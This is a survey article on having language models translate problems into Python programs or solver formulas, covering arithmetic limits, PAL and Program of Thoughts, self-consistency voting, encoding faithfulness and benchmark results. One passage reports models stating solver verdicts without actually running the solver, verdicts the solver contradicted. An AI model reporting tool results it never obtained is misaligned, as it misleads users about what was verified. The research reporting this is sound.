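# Offloading language-model arithmetic and logic to programs and formal solvers: what becomes checkable and what is lost

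## Why models hand calculation and logic to other programs

Offloading means having a language model translate a user's question into a short Python script or a set of logical statements, which conventional software then runs to do the arithmetic or deduction. Researchers have applied the technique to school word problems, logic puzzles, timetables, contracts and mathematical proofs. The calculation becomes exact, and anyone can run it again. But the script or formulas may not express what the user meant, and much of the research on offloading tries to find out how often they do.

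### Arithmetic inside a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) gives the same text on each run, at least in principle, while drawing at random according to the probabilities (sampling) gives different texts. Neither way of picking tokens multiplies the numbers in a problem, so the network has to do any multiplication while it computes probabilities for the next digit. It also has to produce the leading digit first, although long multiplication settles that digit last.

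The resulting errors tend to look reasonable. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, gives an example in which a model answered 26,911 for 299 × 89. The correct product is 26,611. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by 1.1% on average, and accuracy generally fell as the problems required more carrying. Someone who checks only that an answer is about the right size will miss such errors.

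A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Large models then wrote similar steps for new problems and solved many more of them. The model computes each step from text that includes the earlier steps, so one long calculation becomes several short ones.

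The steps are still generated text, and any of them can be wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 in columns. The model got both partial products right, 558 and 4,340, but wrote their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in a wrong answer, they judged 46% almost correct, with only a calculator error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence. An outside program can remove the calculator errors, but if the model misreads the problem, the code it writes will contain the same mistake.

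Without tools or written steps, language models in mid-2026 reached their limit when multiplying numbers of about four digits. In July, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) reported in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but that frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. They give these limits to explain why they tested four-digit numbers, and do not break them down by model. On 1,000 four-digit problems, thirteen models scored from 31.5% (GLM-4.7) to 99.3% (Qwen3.5-397B).

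The top multiplication scores are uncertain. GPT-5.5 reached 98.5%, but the researchers discarded responses in which a model wrote out its steps anyway, which may have left the easier problems. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service but 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. A model that multiplies almost perfectly can evidently still do poorly at other exact arithmetic. On expressions with five to seven nested operations on small numbers, Qwen3.5-397B scored 18.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 99.8%.

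Models that write at length can multiply larger numbers correctly, but they use more tokens and time. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros score 64 and two five-digit numbers score 100. By the paper's fitted curve, GPT-5.4 is right half the time at a score of about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to 100 and began to make errors only around 360, which is roughly a ten-digit number times another. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on test sets that they finished in minutes. A Python interpreter multiplies two ten-digit numbers exactly in far less than a second. For this reason, as Bolton and colleagues note, commercial systems often call a tool for larger calculations.

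### Translate, execute, report

Offloading has three stages. The model translates the question into an encoding, which is a program or set of formulas; another program executes the encoding without using a language model; and the model reports the output as an answer. For the tennis balls, the model might write `5 + 2 * 3`, Python would return 11, and the model would tell the user that Roger has 11 balls. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls these stages formalizing, deciding and narrating. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes them as mappings from natural language to symbols, from symbols to a symbolic answer, and from that answer back to natural language.

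Several kinds of program can do that middle stage:

| Program | What the model writes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Code, nearly always Python | The code's output, or an error message |
| Theorem prover | Premises and a conclusion in formal logic | A proof, or a failure to find one |
| SMT solver | Formulas that combine logic with arithmetic and other data types | "Satisfiable," "unsatisfiable" or "unknown" |
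| Constraint solver | Variables, their possible values and the restrictions on them | Values that meet every restriction, or a finding that none exist |
| Proof checker | A formal statement with its proof | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails |

An SMT solver decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, so it tests entailment indirectly. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used the solver Z3 to decide whether clauses in confidentiality agreements support particular claims. To test whether a clause entails a claim, the solver checks the clause together with the negation of the claim. If the two are "unsatisfiable," meaning they cannot both be true, the claim follows. A second test checks the clause with the claim itself. If those two are unsatisfiable, the clause contradicts the claim, as when an agreement requires the recipient to return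 or destroy all confidential information and the claim is that the recipient may keep some. If neither test returns "unsatisfiable," the clause leaves the claim open.

A model can receive the right verdict from a solver and still report the wrong conclusion. A solver can supply a certificate, which is output that lets others confirm a result without trusting whoever produced it. For "satisfiable" this may be a list of values that anyone can substitute into the formulas, and for "unsatisfiable" a proof that no such values exist. Huang and Deng point out that the certificate applies to the formula, not to the sentence the user reads. They propose having ordinary software compute the conclusion from the verdict and replace the model's conclusion with it.

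### Voting among several chains

Self-consistency is meant to make answers more reliable without an outside program. The user samples several solutions to one problem and takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoning chains per question from PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4%. The method is expected to work because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. In its basic form, it needs final answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

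Majority voting over repeated samples helps less when the samples' errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of samples can count as more than 3.3. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, further sampling only strengthens the wrong majority.

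Models that reason at length before answering also repeat the same wrong answers across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of competition problems, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the matching errors did little overall harm to voting, but agreement between samples is still weaker evidence of correctness than it appears.

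*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) directly compares voting with executed programs. Ma and Zhang gave three open models 150 competition problems and took a majority vote over 16 reasoning chains, which was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared anywhere in the 16 chains in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the chains could have corrected the rest. They then replaced the vote whenever at least six of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. Further attempts in prose by the same model hardly ever changed anything, while executed programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per hundred questions and overturned no correct ones. The gain was modest, and the experiment does not establish that execution caused it, since writing a program may also lead a model to a different approach.

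### Five things "checkable" can mean

Suppose a model encodes the tennis-ball question as `5 + 2 + 3`. The code correctly returns 10, and anyone who runs it again will get the same output. But the answer is wrong because the encoding left out that each can holds three balls. This is a silent error, an unfaithful encoding that runs without an error message and returns a wrong result.

The example shows why "checkable" is too loose a word. It can refer to five different questions:

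1. Does the encoding run?
2. Is the result what the encoding yields?
3. Is the encoding faithful to the original text, with nothing added, dropped or changed?
4. Do the reasons justify the answer?
5. Can someone else repeat the check?

A machine can check whether an encoding runs and whether a result follows from it, and anyone with the files can repeat both checks. But a machine alone can't determine whether the encoding is faithful to the original problem, and it can check reasons only to the extent that the encoding includes them.

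It is easiest to check whether an encoding runs, since the interpreter or solver either accepts it or returns an error. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows common practice and reports how many encodings execute and how many of those give the right answer. The first number measures how well the model writes the formal language, while misreadings of the problem lower the second.

To confirm that a result comes from the encoding, a reader needs evidence that the program ran. In the study of confidentiality agreements, Wang and colleagues asked five models to run a solver on formulas and report its verdict. All five sometimes gave verdicts that the solver contradicted, without having run it. The models' verdicts matched the human labels more often than the solver's did (83.0% against 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6). The solver tended to leave a claim open when the formulas lacked a needed assumption,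 while the models supplied the assumption themselves. Their answers were more accurate but less checkable, and a reader would have needed a log of the run to tell them from the solver's.

Faithfulness is harder to check because the original statement is in ordinary language. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes an AI agent that translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% met the study's criterion for faithfulness. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the criterion rejected, and confirmed that 54 were unfaithful. A valid proof doesn't establish faithfulness either, because its premises may misstate the original, as *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out.

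People can lower the risk by comparing independent translations and checking them against the text. For its set of Chinese logic problems, *HyperLogic* (2026) combined translations by two models with audits and expert review, but it still warns that a shared misreading may have survived.

A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 reasoning chains with correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. Code links the output more closely to the steps, but a program consisting of `print(11)` would pass every automatic test on the tennis-ball problem without containing any reasoning. A proof checker is stricter because it confirms each step from the stated premises to the conclusion, but it doesn't check whether those premises are faithful to the original question.

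Anyone with a saved script or certificate can easily repeat the check without access to the model. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) treats the model's translation of a problem into a formal encoding as a random draw, and repeating the translation may produce a different encoding with a different result. Others can also check a chain of reasoning written in prose, but someone has to read it, and two readers may disagree.

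### When offloading should win

Suppose a model solves a problem in prose in n steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The answer is then correct with probability p^n. Now suppose the model offloads the calculation and succeeds whenever its encoding of the problem is faithful, which happens with probability f. If execution always finishes and the model reports the output correctly, the answer is correct with probability f, however long the calculation.

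Suppose a model working in prose gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, and offloading gives the right answer with probability f = 0.9. Over 5 steps, prose is right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for offloading. Over 50 steps, prose falls to 61%. The two methods are equally accurate at n = ln f / ln p, which is between 10 and 11 steps. This crossover point depends heavily on both inputs. If p rises to 0.999, prose stays ahead for 105 steps. If p stays at 0.99 and f drops to the 57.7% from the Lean study, prose stays ahead for 54, though this figure is only an illustration because translating mathematics into Lean is harder than writing a few lines of Python. Similarly, *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) does not predict that a solver will beat direct answering where a small model already solves the task in one short call, and it predicts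 that translation will be the main bottleneck.

The assumption that steps are independent can make the p^n estimate too high or too low. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula, then tests it on a deliberately routine task. The model gets a list of words with a number assigned to each, and must keep a running total as words come in. When models answered without first reasoning, their accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

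Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, and some handled very long tasks. In a September 2025 test, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula p^n, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. A model that corrects its own mistakes can reach the same accuracy with a higher error rate, because a wrong step no longer ruins the answer. In that case, p^n underestimates how well the model will do when it works in prose.

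Treating f as fixed is also a simplification. A failed run returns an error message, and a second attempt may repair the encoding, which raises f. A longer problem can lower f if it requires more translation. Adding up a list takes one line of Python whether the list has fifty entries or five thousand, so the advantage of offloading grows with every extra step. But a contract with fifty separate conditions needs fifty translations. If each is faithful with probability q, independently of the others, then f is q^50, which falls with length as the accuracy of prose reasoning does.

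## Word problems written as Python programs

School word problems are a convenient first test of offloading because each takes a few lines of Python and has one number for an answer. In November 2022, two groups published nearly the same method. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) described Program-aided Language Models, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) followed shortly afterwards. Both assign the reasoning to the language model and the computing to Python. Chen and colleagues argued for this with the p^n arithmetic above: a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time gets 50 in a row right less than 1% of the time.

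### From a calculator to a whole program

Researchers had already tried parts of the idea. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could write programs for simple mathematical word problems. Wei and colleagues let a model write its chain of thought as usual, then recomputed the equations with a calculator. When Chen and colleagues tried this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attributed the small gain to the rigid software that corrected the equations, which missed many of them. If the model writes the whole solution as a program, software doesn't have to extract equations from prose.

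Both methods start with a prompt that contains a few solved examples, as chain-of-thought prompting does, except that the solutions are code. One of Gao and colleagues' examples asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The solution in the prompt is a program much like this one:

```python
dollars_at_start = 23
bagels_bought = 5
dollars_per_bagel = 3
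total_spent = bagels_bought * dollars_per_bagel
dollars_left = dollars_at_start - total_spent
```

The example leaves out the result, 8. After a few examples like this, the model writes a similar program for the new question, an interpreter runs it once, and the value of the last variable is the answer. Program of Thoughts works the same way, and its programs can also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. Chen and colleagues also tried giving the model an instruction without examples. The model then tended to put its reasoning in comments, which Python ignores, so they slightly lowered the probability of `#`, which starts a comment.

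Sometimes the program's output still has to be converted into an answer. In one multiple-choice problem, the program outputs 2.05, the number of hours after 11 AM when two trains meet, but the options are clock times. Chen and colleagues passed the 2.05 back to the model and asked it to pick an option.

The model writes fewer correct programs when variables have names like `a` and `b`, even though Python would run the bagel program just as well with those names. When Gao and colleagues used meaningless names in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for ordinary chain of thought. Adding comments to explain each variable brought it back to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall, from 71.6% to 60.2%, and accuracy dropped to 45.8% when the model had to write the solution as a single equation. Evidently the model still relies on English words and on working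 in small steps, much as it does in prose.

Running code written by a model is also risky. Chen and colleagues note that such code could delete directories, and they allowed it to import only a fixed set of modules. It is safer to run the code in an isolated environment, where it can't reach the user's files or network.

### Large numbers gained the most

With Codex, programs beat prose on all seven datasets that Chen and colleagues tested with solved examples in the prompt:

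| Dataset | Questions about | Prose (%) | Program (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 |
| AQuA | Multiple-choice algebra | 45.3 | 54.1 | 8.8 |
| SVAMP | Short, simple word problems | 76.4 | 85.2 | 8.8 |
| TabMWP | Word problems with tables | 65.2 | 73.2 | 8.0 |
| FinQA | Financial tables and text | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 |
| ConvFinQA | The same, as a conversation | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
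| TAT-QA | Financial tables and text | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 |

The average gain was 12.1 points. It was also about 12 points in the tests without examples, for which Chen and colleagues added an eighth dataset, MultiArith.

Chen and colleagues attribute the large gains on FinQA and ConvFinQA to numbers in the millions, which Codex often miscalculated in prose. They accepted prose answers on FinQA that were off by up to 0.1%, so errors in the last digits don't explain the gap. With voting over 40 samples per question, prose came within two points of programs on GSM8K (78.0% against 80.0%) but stayed far behind on FinQA (44.4% against 68.1%).

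To test the effect of number size, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits and named the result GSM-Hard. When the model reasoned in prose, its accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones, which suggests that arithmetic caused most of the failures.

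Programs fell too, from 72.0% to 61.2%, although Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as exactly as single digits. Those 11 points must have another cause. Perhaps the large numbers led the model to write different programs, or perhaps some questions stopped making sense once a random number had replaced a realistic one. (Whether programs helped because the model wrote code or because Python ran it is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

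By 2026 the advantage of programs on financial questions looked much smaller. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (Hiray, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,800 new questions about real credit card agreements. Programs raised accuracy by 0.9 to 6.2 points when any answer within 5% of the correct value counted as right. When answers had to be within 0.2%, GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower with programs (68.9%) than without them (70.0%). The questions differ from FinQA's, so the comparison with 2022 is loose.

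Hiray and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. In 35 of them the model had applied the wrong formula or contract rule, and in 27 it had missed a condition. Only seven contained a calculation error, such as miscounting the days between two dates. (An answer could have more than one fault.)

A program can easily leave out a condition. One agreement sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater, plus any overdue or over-limit amounts. If the balance is under $15, the minimum is the balance. A program that computes `max(0.02 * balance, 15)` and adds the extra amounts is right for almost every customer, but it returns $15 instead of $12 for someone who owes $12.

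Chen and colleagues had found much the same in 2022. They read 198 wrong answers that programs had produced on TAT-QA. In 47% the model had given a variable the wrong value, usually by taking the wrong figure from the table or text. In 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both the values and the logic were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. The list has no category for calculation errors because Python did the calculations.

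### A program that leaves out the broken bottles

Suppose a merchant has 347 crates of 86 bottles, 1,204 bottles break, and the rest sell at 1.35 each. A model asked for the revenue might write:

```python
crates = 347
bottles_per_crate = 86
broken_bottles = 1204
price_per_bottle = 1.35

bottles = crates * bottles_per_crate
bottles_sold = bottles - broken_bottles
revenue = bottles_sold * price_per_bottle
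print(f"{revenue:.2f}")
```

The program prints 38661.30. Of the 29,842 bottles, 28,638 were left to sell after breakage. If the model omits the breakage and multiplies `bottles` by the price, the program still runs without an error and prints 40286.70. The mistake is easy to miss because the result is only about 4% too high.

In prose, the same mistake might read "347 crates of 86 bottles make 29,842 bottles, which sell for 40,286.70." To check this, a reader has to redo two multiplications and notice that the broken bottles are missing. With the program, the reader can skip the multiplications and look in the code for each number from the question. Either 1,204 is absent, or the program sets `broken_bottles` and never uses it. Ordinary code-checking tools can flag the unused variable.

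That check can miss errors. The line `revenue = bottles * price_per_bottle - broken_bottles` uses all four numbers and gives 39,082.70, yet it subtracts bottles from money. A reader can see this from the variable names, but Python doesn't track units. The check can also make a correct program look incomplete, because a question may contain a number that the solution should ignore.

There is a little evidence on how well people spot such errors. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Nguyen, 2025) compared four ways of presenting a model's solution. Participants detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary chains of thought, 80.6% in an interactive version of the prose, 82.5% in an interactive program and 85.6% in an interactive graph. Most of the program's advantage over ordinary prose may therefore come from the interactive display. The study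 didn't test a non-interactive program, so it doesn't show whether code by itself is easier to check.

Reading the code also doesn't help to check an answer that didn't come from it. In PAL the answer is always the program's output, but many newer models mix prose and code in one long solution. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) reports a test of whether the final answer appears in the output of at least one block of code. For several models, a large share of the answers did not appear there, which suggests that the models had worked them out in prose.

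### How far reasoning was separated from calculation

Chen and colleagues' subtitle describes their method as disentangling computation from reasoning. It does so in one sense, since Python performs every calculation in the program. But switching from prose to code can also affect the reasoning itself. In *How Do Humans Write Code?*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) found cases where the model reasoned less well in code than in prose.

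Li and colleagues counted the problems that a model solved in prose but got wrong with a program, and called these code translation errors. GPT-4-turbo made them on 2.1% of SVAMP problems and on 13.1% of problems in NumGLUE, a dataset that relies more on understanding language. Larger models didn't make fewer of these errors. Across five datasets, the average rate for MAmmoTH-Coder, an open model trained for mathematics, was 8.3% with 7 billion parameters and 8.7% with 34 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to models seeing far more prose than code in training.

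They conclude that programs introduce more reasoning errors than prose does. Their count doesn't quite show this, because it includes problems that prose got right and programs got wrong, but not the reverse. On the same five datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8% with programs and 33.3% in prose. Given a code translation error rate of 8.3%, programs must have solved nearly half of the problems that prose got wrong. Many of the prose failures were presumably calculation errors, but some may have been reasoning errors. Part of the 8.3% could also be ordinary variation, since two attempts in the same format sometimes disagree.

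Human-Think Language trains a model to write a full chain of thought first and then a program based on it. For part of the training, the model sees almost none of the question while it writes the program, so the program has to follow the prose. Average accuracy on eight datasets rose from 59.8% to 66.3% for the version built on CodeLlama-7B, and code translation errors fell from 8.3% to 4.0%. Python did the arithmetic before and after the change, so the improvement must have come from better programs, and reasoning in prose first evidently helped the model write them.

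The arrangement can also lower accuracy when the model reasons poorly in prose. On a set of Chinese problems, the original CodeLlama-based model was right only 14.1% of the time in prose and 34.7% with programs. Human-Think Language lowered the accuracy with programs to 31.8%. Payoungkhamdee, Tuchinda and colleagues note in *Towards Better Understanding of Program-of-Thought Reasoning in Cross-Lingual and Multilingual Environments* that programs take the calculation away from the model, but it then has to write a program from a question that isn't in English.

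### The same problems with new numbers

If a model has worked out the structure of a problem, changing the numbers in the problem should change only the values at the top of its program. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, tested six models on 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 versions of them with different numbers. They did the same with a smaller set from MATH, a collection of harder problems.

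On GSM8K, all six models lost less accuracy with programs than in prose. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 97.3% to 72.6% in prose and from 94.6% to 80.1% with programs. Across the models, accuracy with programs still dropped by 8 to 20 percentage points.

The results on MATH are harder to interpret. Programs reduced the drop in accuracy for five of the six models, but four of the six solved fewer renumbered problems with programs than in prose. Qwen-3-8B's drop shrank from 45 points to 11, largely because its score on the original problems was already low with programs, at 47% compared with 90% in prose.

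Some of the drop on GSM8K may come from errors in the answer key. The key is wrong for about 8% of the renumbered problems (17% for MATH), so a perfect solver would appear to lose about 8 points. But Zhou and colleagues report that removing these problems changed the gap only modestly.

Rounding accounts for another part. If a question asks for the minimum number of boxes for 24 books at 6 per box, a program that divides without rounding up gives the right answer only because 24 is divisible by 6. With 25 books, it returns a fraction. The missing rounding step is a real flaw in the encoding, but it causes an error only when the numbers don't divide evenly. When Zhou and colleagues rounded such results automatically, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on renumbered problems rose from 69.2% to 76.0%.

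Zhou and colleagues then trained two of the models on correct programs for GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by about five points on both the original and the renumbered problems, so the gap in accuracy between the two sets barely changed. The number of problems it got wrong in every version rose from 20 to 48. They call this "consistency without correctness," which is a little harsh given that accuracy improved. Still, consistent behavior across different numbers doesn't show that a model's method is right.

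GSM-Symbolic, a better-known benchmark of this kind, consists of 100 GSM8K questions, each with 50 variants that use different names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who created it, found that 25 models did worse on the variants and took this as a sign that language models don't really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with 20 of the models, all open and under 30 billion parameters, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also noticed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When the models answered in prose, larger numbers went with lower accuracy for four of the eight. When they were asked for Python code instead, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of them, which is what we would expect if Python is doing the arithmetic.

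A stronger model may make few arithmetic errors for a program to fix on problems this easy. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and changed problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model solved each problem in prose, with a single PAL-style program, and with code written in steps, where it saw each step's output before writing the next.

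| Method | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Right on the original, wrong on the changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 97.9 | 96.6 | 18 |
| Single program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 31 |
| Code in steps | 96.4 | 95.0 | 25 |

Prose did best in every column, but the methods did not differ significantly in how often changes altered the result (p = 0.096). The significance test also assumes that each method was run on different problems, but all three were run on the same ones. The 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates, so one odd question can count many times.

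That seems to have happened with Problem 91. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis." The number of cannolis could be the 60 he has just bought or the 100 he now owns. On the changed versions, both code methods failed 9 times out of 11 and prose failed twice. This template accounts for about half the gap between prose and single programs in the last column.

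Kutakh argues that Haiku can do grade-school arithmetic unaided, so writing a program brings no benefit and adds the risk of a bad translation. Results from an earlier benchmark, GSM-Plus, fit this explanation. In Kutakh's summary, performance dropped slightly less with programs than with prose when the numbers were changed (11.8% against 14.0%), but more when irrelevant information was added to the question (40.6–43.9% against 31.8–39.4%).

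Working in steps didn't prevent misreadings either. Problem 72 asks how many hours a week Mike spends writing to his pen pals. He has three left and writes each of them two five-page letters at six minutes a page, which comes to three hours. When the model wrote code in steps, it answered six on all eight copies of the original question. Presumably the code ran and gave the model no error message to react to.

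The benchmark's answer to Problem 45 is probably wrong. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and already owns 17 plants. Each plant grows 12 inches wide, and Pat wants 1.5 feet between plants. At 2.5 feet per plant there is room for 44, so Pat needs 27 more, which cost $162 at $6 each. All three methods gave roughly that answer every time, and the benchmark marked every answer wrong. Its answer of $342 allows only 1.5 feet per plant, which ignores the width of the plants themselves.

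## Whether the gain comes from the code or from running it

Chen and colleagues compared chains of thought with Program of Thoughts, in which the model writes its reasoning in Python instead of English and an interpreter, rather than the model, computes the result. Either difference could raise accuracy. Writing code may help a model lay out a problem clearly, in which case the program would be useful even if nobody ran it. If only the interpreter matters, an unexecuted program should be no better than prose.

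Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it by adding an intermediate method. The model writes a program, traces it in its own text without an interpreter, and reports the resulting value. If this method beats reasoning in prose, the gain comes from writing code, because the language model does the calculation in both cases. If running the same program in Python does better still, the further gain comes from the interpreter.

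### Simulated and executed programs

Suppose the question is how many ways there are to make 50 cents from coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents. A short program can build up the answer from smaller amounts:

```python
ways = [1] + [0] * 50
for coin in (1, 5, 10, 25):
    for amount in range(coin, 51):
        ways[amount] += ways[amount - coin]
print(ways[50])
```

Python prints 49 almost instantly. A model that simulates the program has to do 163 additions in text while keeping track of a table with 51 entries. If it gets each addition right 99% of the time, it will get all 163 right about 19% of the time.

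Tong and colleagues used 40 similar tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, shortest paths and optimization. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, giving 20,034 comparisons of the three methods.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21 | | |
| Simulated code | 17.37 | 0.15 | −0.30 to 0.61 |
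| Executed code | 48.84 | 31.47 | 29.20 to 33.71 |

Writing a program made almost no difference on average unless Python ran it. The first interval rules out an average effect of one point or more in either direction, which is stronger evidence that the effect is negligible than simply failing to find a difference.

Because both methods used the same programs, the results can also be compared problem by problem:

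| | Simulation right (%) | Simulation wrong (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution right | 15.76 | 33.08 | 48.84 |
| Execution wrong | 1.61 | 49.55 | 51.16 |
| Total | 17.37 | 82.63 | 100 |

Execution alone succeeded in 33.08% of cases and simulation alone in 1.61%, a difference of 31.47 points in favor of execution. When a program was correct, the model that wrote it reached the right answer by simulation only about a third of the time (15.76 out of 48.84). When a program was wrong or failed to run, the model still answered correctly about 3% of the time. Tong and colleagues treat that as an upper limit on how often models recover from bad code, since a model may ignore its program and answer the question directly.

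The models wrote the program, the simulation and the answer in one response, so the answer may not have depended on the program. If it often didn't, simulated code would score about the same as prose no matter how well suited code is to reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an unexecuted program adds little to a response, but weaker evidence about how well models reason in code.

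### Where the 31 points come from

All six models gained at least 23 points from execution:

| Model | Prose (%) | Simulated code (%) | Executed code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

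The difference between prose and simulated code was statistically significant for two models. Codestral, which Mistral built for programming, did slightly better with simulated code, and GPT-4o mini did slightly worse. Haiku was the best of the six in prose but only fifth with executed code. Nearly a third of Haiku's failed programs timed out.

The gain varied much more by type of task. Six of the tasks are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. They make up about a third of the problems but account for more than half of the 31-point gap. On these tasks, accuracy was 69.7% when the code was executed and 16.8% when a model simulated it. The programs could call scientific libraries, including PuLP, which passes optimization problems to a solver. A program that does this may be a few lines long, but a model simulating it has to find the best solution by itself. Some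 of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from algorithms inside the libraries rather than from exact execution of steps the model wrote out.

On three basic arithmetic tasks, execution raised accuracy from 47.3% to 86.2%. The gap between execution and the other methods also widened as problems got larger, for example with more digits or more constraints. On ten other tasks, no method solved any problem. One group of these tasks includes sorting, which Python does with a single command, so the zeros may reflect mismatched answer formats more than difficulty. These zeros lower all three averages and, if anything, make the gap look smaller.

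Executed code still failed on about half the problems. Of the failures that Tong and colleagues classified, 70% were silent errors, in which the program ran to the end but returned a wrong answer. Another 9% had syntax errors, 12% crashed and 9% ran out of time. The models had only one attempt, so they couldn't use error messages to repair their programs.

### Why code might be no worse than prose

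Tong and colleagues also argue mathematically that code is no worse than prose for writing down reasoning. They represent a piece of reasoning as two sets of numbers. The core, B, contains everything that determines the answer. For the coin problem, this would be the rule for filling in the table, the starting values and the amount. The rest, U, is surface detail such as variable names. They model the correct answer as θ·B plus random noise, and a reader predicts it with a linear rule, a·B + v·U.

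The argument depends on an assumption about prose. It has the same core as code and the same surface detail, plus extra variation η from the many ways of phrasing a sentence. This variation averages zero whatever the core and the code's surface detail are, so it gives no hint of the answer. The mean squared error of any linear rule then splits into separate terms (E stands for the average):

```text
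error with code  = core error + E[(v·U)²]
error with prose = core error + E[(v·U)²] + E[(v·η)²]
```

The last term can't be negative, so no linear rule does worse with code than with prose. A rule that ignores surface detail has v = 0 and does equally well with both.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that prose and code have the same core, but in practice they may not. For example, a program that leaves out the broken bottles lacks part of the core that a careful paragraph would include. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when code omits something relevant.

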